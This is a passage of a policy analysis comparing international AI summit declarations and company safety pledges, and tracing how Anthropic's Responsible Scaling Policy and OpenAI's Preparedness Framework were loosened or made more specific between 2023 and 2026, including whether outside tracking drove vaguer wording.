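The Seoul signatories also reaffirmed the eight White House commitments, in a single sentence that left out most of the detail.

| Subject | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | For all major releases in scope, with attention to five listed areas, including self-replication | For "severe and novel threats" |
| Security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | Access only for staff whose jobs require it, and a programme to detect insider threats | Investment in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards |
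| Flaws found by outsiders | Bounties, contests or prizes | "Incentivize" discovery and reporting |
| Public reporting | A report for each significant new model, with listed contents | Reporting of capabilities, limitations and suitable uses |

This is the clearest case of vaguer wording in the company pledges. It mattered most for the seven Seoul signatories that had never signed the White House version, including Mistral AI, Samsung and xAI. The other nine had already made the more detailed promises, which the Seoul text did not cancel.

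Tracking is an unlikely cause, because the first of the main trackers, AI Lab Watch, had launched only three weeks earlier. The drafters were probably summarising familiar commitments to make room for the new ones on frameworks and thresholds, which take up most of the text.

### Usage statistics and language tests

The New Delhi pledge covers different subjects. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pledge's thirteen signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and the Indian company Sarvam AI, promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve their testing in under-represented languages and cultures.

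According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), the statistics are due by the next summit. The consultancy expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, a voluntary template for describing how an organisation manages AI risks. Anyone will therefore be able to see in 2027 whether a company has published its statistics. The commitment is much less specific about what the statistics must contain, and a single page of averages might satisfy it. Companies may publish the data themselves or through international collaborations (Kumar, 2026, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*), and the second option could make it harder to tell who has contributed.

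The promise about languages also leaves companies free to choose their own tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the promise "clear, albeit nonbinding", but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Companies often rely on translated tests, and a health test translated from English into an Indian language may omit the questions about tuberculosis that Indian users ask. A company could run such a test and truthfully say it had kept its promise. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results regularly and give independent researchers access, which would let outsiders judge how good the tests are as well as whether they were run.

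TIME reported that the companies that made the New Delhi pledge did not overtly refer to earlier summits' work on AI risks. Because the pledge doesn't restate any earlier safety promises, it is a poor test of whether such promises became vaguer.

### Scores for the White House commitments

The White House created no mechanism to monitor its commitments. A year after the first seven companies signed, MIT Technology Review journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked them what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues produced the first comprehensive scoring in 2025, based on evidence that companies had published by the end of 2024.

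Two of the four researchers independently scored each company on their 30 yes-or-no questions, using documents the team had collected by hand and with an AI search tool. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the question described. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of items, and all four discussed the rest. They name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. Just over half the scores were positive, so two people awarding points at random in the same proportion would have agreed about half the time, which makes 76% respectable but not high.

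The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, and Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the commitments suited the first group's business better.

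The averages for individual commitments need more care:

- Companies scored 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them earned the points automatically because they made no such models. The other half averaged 84%.
- They scored 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. A reward scheme has to be public to work, so a zero here is fairly good evidence that a company had none.
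- They scored 17% for protecting model weights, with eleven companies at zero. Here a zero may only mean that a company keeps its security arrangements private, which it had never promised not to do.

Vague wording protected companies less reliably than the monitoring hypothesis implies. It sometimes helped, as when Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps despite contradictory behaviour because the text set no better standard. But only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, and no company earned the one for helping citizens understand AI. When credit requires positive evidence, a vague promise can be as hard to prove kept as to prove broken, so companies have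 less to gain from loose wording.

These scores show that companies had signed vague promises before anyone was systematically checking them. The White House text stayed the same after September 2023, so the scores can't show whether tracking changes wording.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge was easier to track because trackers could start by looking for a document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published the month after the deadline, lists twelve companies with frameworks, ten of which were among the sixteen original signatories. The six signatories not listed were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu.ai.

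METR found capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, in nine of the twelve frameworks. Among the ten original signatories, only Cohere and Naver lacked them. This wasn't necessarily a breach, because the Seoul text also allowed companies to define thresholds by estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which they deployed a model. The Midas Project uses letter grades to try to capture these differences in quality, but unlike a count of published documents, the grades depend on the grader's view of what a good framework contains.

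The summit date probably had some effect. METR's 2024 edition compared only three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some companies might have published a framework anyway, but it's unlikely that so many would have done so within nine months without a summit to aim for.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began, MLex (2025) reported that the UK government had just added more Chinese companies to the list of signatories too. Any newcomer that didn't already have a framework had almost no chance of keeping the commitment on time.

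### Four state declarations

The declarations contain far less that an outsider could check than the Seoul company pledge, and this was already true in 2023.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | About 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | About 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
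| References to AI safety | 15 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Typical verbs | "Affirm", "resolve" | "Affirm", "recognize" | "Affirm", "note" | "Recognize", "take note" |
| Named thresholds | None | None, but ministers agreed to work on shared ones | None | None |
| Deadline | None | Threshold proposals before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Duty to report on delivery | None | None | None | None |
| What an outsider could check | Whether cooperation continued | Whether the proposals appeared | Very little | Whether the planned platforms exist |

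Singh and colleagues counted the references to safety in the declarations, which fell from 15 to 0. This count measures how much the declarations discuss safety, not how precise they are. A declaration could mention safety 15 times without committing anyone to anything, and the Bletchley declaration came fairly close to that. Countries agreed to identify risks of shared concern and develop their own policies to deal with them, and almost any policy would meet that commitment.

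Vague wording did not prevent action, though. Singh and colleagues describe a "Bletchley effect", in which the UK, the United States, Singapore and the EU set up AI safety institutes. Leaders meeting in Seoul called for more institutes and an international network to connect them.

On the second day of the Seoul summit, ministers made the most checkable promise by governments, agreeing to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes an "ambition" of having proposals ready to discuss before the Paris summit. Under that wording, a government that tried and failed could still say it had kept its promise. The Paris statement contained no shared thresholds and focused on sustainability, human rights and inclusion.

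In New Delhi, governments used weaker verbs as well as changing the subject. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, contains "take note" six times and "voluntary" ten times. Countries recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. Their firmest promise about joint action, that they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, is too vague for anyone to show that a country has broken it. GDN Online reported that the declaration had no concrete commitments, and the text supports this.

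### Did tracking loosen these texts?

One episode fits the monitoring hypothesis. At Bletchley, four leading developers made a fairly concrete promise to let governments test their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Seoul commitments, made a month later, were weaker and vaguer. Signatories promised only that they "should" consider evaluation results "as appropriate", with home governments as one possible evaluator.

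But most of the sixteen Seoul companies had not made the Bletchley promise, so softer language may have been needed to get them to sign. Negotiators had also probably drafted much of the text before Politico's story appeared. And if the story had made companies wary of being caught breaking a promise, it would be odd for them to agree in the same document to publish a framework by a set date.

The New Delhi pledge gives the hypothesis little support either. At least seven of its signatories had also signed in Seoul, and they accepted another deadline even though trackers had publicly counted who met the earlier one. But they had little risk of breaking the new promise, because publishing usage statistics is much easier than holding back a profitable model. Companies made no new promises about severe risks in New Delhi, which could reflect fear of trackers, but the Indian government's wish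 for a summit about AI's practical uses seems enough to explain it.

Tracking is the weakest explanation for the vagueness of the state declarations. The main trackers watch companies, and none of them grades governments on whether they have kept the promises made at Bletchley or Paris, so governments had little to fear from a more specific text.

### Agenda, signatures and politics

The summits' wider agenda explains much of the decline in references to safety. Each host chose new themes, and India organised its summit around "people, planet and progress". Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) describes how a forum on AI safety had become a venue for governments to make deals with AI companies.

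However, the agenda doesn't explain the vague verbs. India cared strongly about affordable access to AI, but the declaration was no firmer on access than on security. Countries only took note of a charter on access, which was "voluntary and non-binding". If the summit's priorities had simply changed, we would expect more specific promises on the new ones.

The search for signatures explains the verbs better. India's government delayed the declaration by a day to get as many signatories as possible, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The Asia Group also credits the non-binding approach with making it easier for diverse countries to join. Breadth can't fully explain the wording, since Bletchley had already brought together the United States, China and the EU around a text about safety. But that text was also very hard to break,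 as we would expect if broad agreement usually requires loose promises.

Politics best explains why the word "safety" disappeared. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, where the United States refused to sign a statement with six references to AI safety. It signed the New Delhi declaration, which had none. TIME reported that a US official told the New Delhi summit, "we totally reject global governance of AI". A working group there had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of tools for testing AI, which appears to be in the declaration as the "Trusted AI Commons". By then, the UK and the United States had renamed their safety institutes, the best known of any government's. The UK's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

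Still, the new American administration can't fully explain the change in Paris, because planning for that summit must have been well advanced by the time Trump took office. The UK's behaviour is harder to explain. Its government changed in July 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits. It declined to sign in Paris partly because the statement was unclear on global governance and did not go far enough on national security, but it signed in New Delhi a year later. The New Delhi declaration refers to security, which suited the UK's new emphasis, but contains even less about who should govern AI and how. If vagueness had been the UK's main objection in Paris, it should have objected in New Delhi too.

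## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Successive summit texts are hard to compare because different organisations signed them. Comparing versions of a single company's safety framework avoids that problem. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record of these frameworks and predates the main trackers. By November 2026, Anthropic's public log listed nine versions, the newest being 3.4.

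Anthropic (2023) built the policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which it modelled loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Each level matches a degree of danger with safeguards that protect the model from theft and others that limit what people can do with it. Anthropic placed its models at the time in ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The company planned to define ASL-4 and above later.

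The table follows three commitments from that first version.

| Commitment | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 and 2.2 (October 2024, May 2025) | Versions 3.0 and 3.4 (February and July 2026) | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards lag | "Commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | "Act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", plus a narrower pause in training | Delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Weaker in 2024; weaker, vaguer and partly relocated in 2026 |
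| Full assessment of a model | After every 4x rise in effective compute, and every three months | After a 4x rise, or after six months of accumulated improvements | No such trigger, but a Risk Report every three to six months | Weaker in 2024; removed in 2026, with a partial replacement |
| Security audits | "Mandatory external reviews" | Plans for audits, with findings shared on "an appropriate cadence" | No clause | More detailed but more hedged in 2024; removed in 2026 |

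### From a pause to a conditional delay

In version 1.0, the duty to pause applied whenever Anthropic's ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to make them safe. The company described what it would do if a test suggested that a model in training was nearing the next level and the matching security measures weren't ready:

1. It would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
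2. If the danger was real, it would not resume until it had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place.
3. If the model had already passed the next level, it would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause, and it allowed few exceptions to its rules. It said it might loosen them substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote, it rejected the argument that a dangerous model of its own would be acceptable if other companies' models were dangerous too.

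The language changed in version 2.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) commits the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic can't yet provide. On its own, this is vaguer than a commitment to pause, because almost any quick response might qualify and only Anthropic would judge which risks were acceptable.

The details that follow are much firmer. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures, but only if these gave the same assurance as the full safeguards. Otherwise the company would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. Anthropic also wrote that if another model in training proved at least as capable, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

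The 2024 policy still included a promise to pause, with a trigger and a condition for resuming. Anthropic had weakened the promise mainly by adding ways to avoid pausing. Besides the temporary measures, it added a footnote about competitors. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would be small. It had rejected much the same reasoning a year earlier. If it did lower the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

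Version 2.0 has a changelog of what Anthropic considered the most notable changes. The changelog doesn't mention the competitor footnote or the removal of the promise about finances.

Version 3.0 dropped the general duty to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could greatly accelerate AI research itself:

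- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

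Neither commitment applies if a reckless competitor is close behind. Anthropic considers a situation like this likely enough to prepare for, so the new promise may not bind the company when safeguards matter most.

The new promise is also vaguer. Outsiders can't see what unreleased models competitors have or what Anthropic believes about its lead. If the company kept training without adequate safeguards, someone tracking the promise couldn't tell whether Anthropic had broken it or had stopped believing it was ahead.

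Some of the old requirements now appear elsewhere in the document as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, give the example of security strong enough to stop theft by state-backed attackers. They also point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

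In April 2026, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* clarified that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances. In version 3.4 (2026), Anthropic says that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The promise is probably sincere, but Anthropic could keep it by considering a pause and deciding against one.

### When a model needs a full assessment

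Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with gains in training efficiency. Three times the computing power and 1.5 times the efficiency would count as a 4.5-fold increase. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements made after the main training.

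In version 2.0, the company kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power behind leading models had grown about 4.2-fold a year and efficiency about 2.8-fold, or nearly 12-fold together. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes just under seven months, so the three-month rule would usually have required a test sooner. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halved how often the company had to test. This clearly weakened the commitment, but the new rule was as specific as the old one.

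Anthropic said it lengthened the interval between tests because frequent deadlines had pushed its teams to test often instead of well. That is plausible, since serious testing can take weeks, and the longer interval may have improved safety.

Other parts of the testing rules did become vaguer in 2024. Originally, a model would trigger the autonomy threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, where passing meant succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic also aimed to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute between the point where a model triggered its tests and the point where it became dangerous. Version 2.0 replaced these rules with a requirement that staff make a convincing case that the model was far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic argued that preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to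 approve each one.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the case was good enough. In an online discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter understood their role as only approving or rejecting a case that others had prepared. Even so, it would be much harder for an outsider to show that the executives had accepted a poor argument than it would have been to check from the results whether a model passed half the tasks.

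Version 3.0 drops both the fourfold and six-month triggers. Instead, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, and an analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those already covered. The new schedule is easier for outsiders to check, because they can see whether a report has appeared. But the capability trigger is vaguer, and the duty to report does not strictly require testing. For testing, the company promises only to put "significant effort" into investigating the risks.

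### The missing security audits

In 2023 Anthropic promised "mandatory external reviews" but didn't say who would carry them out, how often they would happen or whether it would publish anything about them. A tracker would have had trouble showing that the company had failed to hold one.

Version 2.0 kept this wording for ASL-2 and added a longer passage for ASL-3. Anthropic would "develop plans" to audit its security and share the findings with management. It expected the audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, a sample of its security controls, and attempted break-ins by renowned outside experts. The new passage made it much clearer what an audit would involve but gave weaker assurance that one would happen, because Anthropic might have met the commitment by planning audits without completing any.

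The audit passage was still in version 2.2 but is not in version 3.0. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", but does not mention audits. It also still commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, so a reviewer could find full compliance even if a company's models were easy to steal.

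This change is best described as removal, or as relocation if Anthropic has moved the audits to another document, such as the one it wrote to comply with the law. Either way, the company's announcement of version 3.0 doesn't mention the audits or the fourfold trigger, and the changelog describes the update only as a "comprehensive rewrite". Both losses were therefore silent changes, although Anthropic was open about giving up the pause.

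### Edits that were clearer but demanded less

In several smaller revisions, Anthropic made a commitment both more specific and less demanding. The best example is version 2.2, from May 2025, when the company first activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

Before version 2.2, the ASL-3 security standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and readers had to guess who counted as highly sophisticated. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", and defined sophisticated insiders as anyone who has access to systems that process model weights or can request even temporary access. The new boundary is far clearer, but the standard does not cover some of the people best placed to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick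 that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft.

Anthropic had also promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance. Version 3.4 instead promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff see a lightly redacted version. The new promise specifies a number, but it allows the company to keep its most sensitive findings from many of its staff.

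The threshold for automated research also became more precise. In version 3.0, it was the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. For example, suppose computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for ninefold progress. Doubling the rate of progress would produce 81-fold progress (9 × 9) in a year, while doubling researchers' productivity might produce much less.

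In version 3.4, the company compares progress with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. The threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady, a case that some readers would have expected it to cover. A model could also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. An outsider with the right data could apply this definition more easily than the old one.

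### Why Anthropic gave up the hard thresholds

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for version 3.0 in its announcement. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and the company couldn't meet the higher requirements alone. Biological risk illustrates the ambiguity. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

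Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has made a more uncomfortable argument about incentives:

1. Once a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required protection against theft by state-backed attackers.
2. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years, but Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing or slowing down drastically.
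3. Pausing would have done serious damage to the company, and Karnofsky thought it would bring little public benefit while competitors carried on.
4. Staff therefore faced heavy pressure to conclude that a model was below the threshold, or that the safeguards were on track.

Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict if-then promise can be less useful to outsiders than it appears. A tracker can verify that the text has a threshold and a consequence, and give the promise a high mark. If the company also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, it can avoid breaking the promise by interpreting the evidence in its own favor.

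Some evidence supports the argument. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required a detailed argument about the model's risks, not a pause, so the stakes were lower than in the cases that worried Karnofsky most. Still, the company had a lot of room for interpretation.

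The later threshold for automated research offers a rough comparison. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Under version 3.4, meeting it does not automatically require a pause. If honesty is easier when the consequences are smaller, we would expect an announcement like this. But the models had also had nine more months to improve, so one announcement can't show whether the smaller consequences made the difference.

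The argument about incentives doesn't show that Anthropic had to abandon the pause. Anthropic could instead have addressed the incentives by letting an independent body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky, explaining the related decision not to require outside review immediately, says that almost nobody has experience of such reviews and that a bad reviewer could do a lot of damage. Those are reasonable grounds for moving carefully, but Anthropic still judges its own thresholds for now. In version 3.0, it promised a full outside review only when a highly capable model was involved and the public report had significant redactions.

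### People who relied on the promise

Critics complained, with good reason, that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. A reader could fairly conclude that Anthropic would pause even if others did not.

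Reliance matters because people may have acted on what the policy said. An employee might have joined Anthropic, or an official might have thought a law less urgent, because they believed the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind. When the text changed, neither could recover what they had given up.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, and that he bears much of the responsibility for the change. In defence of the change, he argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and always said that it might relax key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He says that he never thought voluntary policies should make careful companies slow down alone, and that a lone pause might look alarmist and encourage competitors. He also argues that abandoning the promise when a pause was due would have been worse than changing it early and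 explaining why.

His point about competitors is much more convincing for the 2024 version than for the original. In 2023, the exception covered extreme emergencies, and the company explicitly refused to excuse its own risks by pointing to other companies' models. Williams and Freund also describe the original exception as narrow and say Anthropic broadened it a year later. People who relied on the first version had little warning that ordinary competition could end the promise.

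The case for changing early is stronger. If Anthropic was never going to pause alone, a firm promise misled everyone who read it, and the new text is at least a better guide to what the company will do. The Clemson experiment involved the same choice, since giving an honest range could be better than giving a precise answer that was knowingly false.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They think that dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a striking public warning, and a report in which the company admits to high risk but defends the release will not have the same effect. But they already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also note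 that existing safeguards remain in place.

They have two other worries that a more honest text does not resolve. The first is that other developers may copy the weaker promises without adding anything in return. The second is that Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of capability. These promises would have been easy to keep and to check, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why they are missing.

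### What became more specific

The rewrite also added commitments. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Williams and Freund describe as a list of specific goals for the coming months and years. The company calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will openly grade its own progress. It also says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier only because the company is failing to reach it.

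In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the goals. It said it had launched several ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. This public record of completed goals is more than the old policy offered for its distant requirements. However, people outside the company cannot judge the quality of the report because they cannot read it.

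Risk Reports are easier to check because trackers can compare their dates with Anthropic's rules without the company's cooperation. Anthropic published the first in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, within the promised six months. Under a rule introduced in July, a report can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. The August report covers events up to 15 July, exactly 30 days before it was published.

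In version 3.2, Anthropic also gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body it consults about changes to the policy. The trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval when choosing reviewers. Since version 3.4, Anthropic must disclose where it has removed material from a public report.

Anthropic's record of its own edits has improved less evenly. Its log provides redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4, but not for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed far more. Readers must compare the documents themselves to find some major changes, such as the removal of the security audits.

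The newest promises are among the most precise. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Neither number appears in version 3.4 of the policy. Someone inside the company could check whether it had kept these promises, but outsiders can't see when a training run starts or which model the researchers are using.

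Precision is again a poor guide to how much a promise demands. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei also said that Anthropic would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This hold could last much longer than six weeks, but it has no stated end date or standard for the filters to meet.

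### Does anyone blame outside scrutiny?

Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky says that outside monitoring led the company to loosen its wording, and Williams and Freund don't suggest it either. They all point to competition, politics, uncertain tests and requirements that Anthropic couldn't meet alone. Their silence about monitoring is only weak evidence against its influence, because a company would be unlikely to admit that it had made a promise vaguer to avoid being caught breaking it. But the stated reasons fit the policy's text reasonably well, since the largest changes came as the models approached thresholds that would trigger expensive requirements.

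In the one case where Anthropic credits outside readers for a change, they made the policy clearer. Anthropic wrote version 3.1 after readers pointed out two unclear passages. The new version better defined the threshold for automated research and clarified, without adding a commitment, that the company remained free to pause.

Anthropic's review of its own compliance gives the monitoring hypothesis more support. In October 2024, the company reported that it had fallen short of the original policy in four ways:

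- It had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the listed autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- Its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic concluded that it needed better tracking of its compliance and "more flexibility" in the policy. Version 2.0 doubled the interval between tests, stopped relying on a preset list of tasks and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic had found that it missed some of its precise commitments, and it loosened those. This is very close to what the hypothesis predicts, except that Anthropic did the checking itself.

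Learning explains the same edits about as well as fear of exposure does. Anthropic says the science of testing couldn't support a precise sixfold margin, and if so, the number gave readers false confidence. The three-day delay was also a trivial breach, which Anthropic disclosed voluntarily. If it had mainly feared exposure, it could have lengthened the interval without telling anyone it had missed a deadline.

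Karnofsky comes closest to describing an effect of outside pressure. He has said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had known people would treat any later loosening as dishonourable. He presents this as a lesson about how to write promises, not as a reason for version 3.0. But if other developers draw the same lesson, scrutiny could have its largest effect on the first versions of their promises, which they would write more cautiously and which trackers could not compare with anything earlier.

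## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the dispute over its wording

Zhu found that OpenAI has published two labelled versions of its Preparedness Framework, a beta in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused the company of ignoring a requirement in version 2, and OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". The case shows that a company can point to unclear wording when a tracker alleges a breach.

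Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several categories, such as cybersecurity, before and after adding safeguards. It could release only models rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and continue developing only those rated high or below.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. This test is vaguer than the earlier one, a score of medium, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient. But the company gave a good reason for the change in its change log. It had planned to repeat its capability tests on the safeguarded model, and it came to see this as flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous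 requests might do badly on such a test and still help anyone who found a way around the refusals.

### What the change log left out

The change log has twelve items, but it omits several changes that loosened the framework.

| Subject | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | Type of change | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access | OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, "when available and feasible" | Weaker and vaguer | No |
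| Fine-tuned and distilled models | Tests on versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Variants of a model below High "ordinarily" need no extra safety measures | Weaker and more hedged | No, though one item covers testing methods in general |
| When to test | As often as needed, including after every doubling of effective compute | Before release, and during development "if justified" | Weaker and vaguer | No |
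| Rivals without safeguards | No clause | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, under stated conditions | Weaker but fairly specific | Yes |

The original promise of outside access was already loose because it named no organisation or date, but OpenAI would clearly have broken it by releasing a model that no outside researcher or government could test. Under version 2, the same release might not break any commitment, because OpenAI decides whether a release warrants outside testing. The passage on outside testing also no longer mentions governments.

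In the beta, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit the test results, at intervals set by its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. Version 2 has no equivalent promise, but it requires regular outside security audits for models that reach High. OpenAI may also do more than its wording requires. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), it promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test its Astra model.

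The change for fine-tuned and distilled models is in a footnote. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If the original model was below High, the footnote exempts its variants unless there is "reason to believe" that their capability has increased significantly. This sensibly avoids retesting every compressed copy, but it is riskier for fine-tuned models because the extra training may add a dangerous skill, and testing is the main way to detect that.

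OpenAI also changed how it uses fine-tuning in its own tests. Under the beta, it would fine-tune a model for a particular kind of misuse to see how dangerous the model could become. Version 2 still calls for testing a model that rarely refuses, but it gives fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release the model's weights.

The most precise testing trigger in the beta framework was a doubling of effective compute, which was stricter than the fourfold increase in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI dropped this trigger without comment, and Anthropic later dropped its own.

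The clause about rivals is the one change in the table that OpenAI announced. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if it does four things:

1. It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
2. It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
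4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

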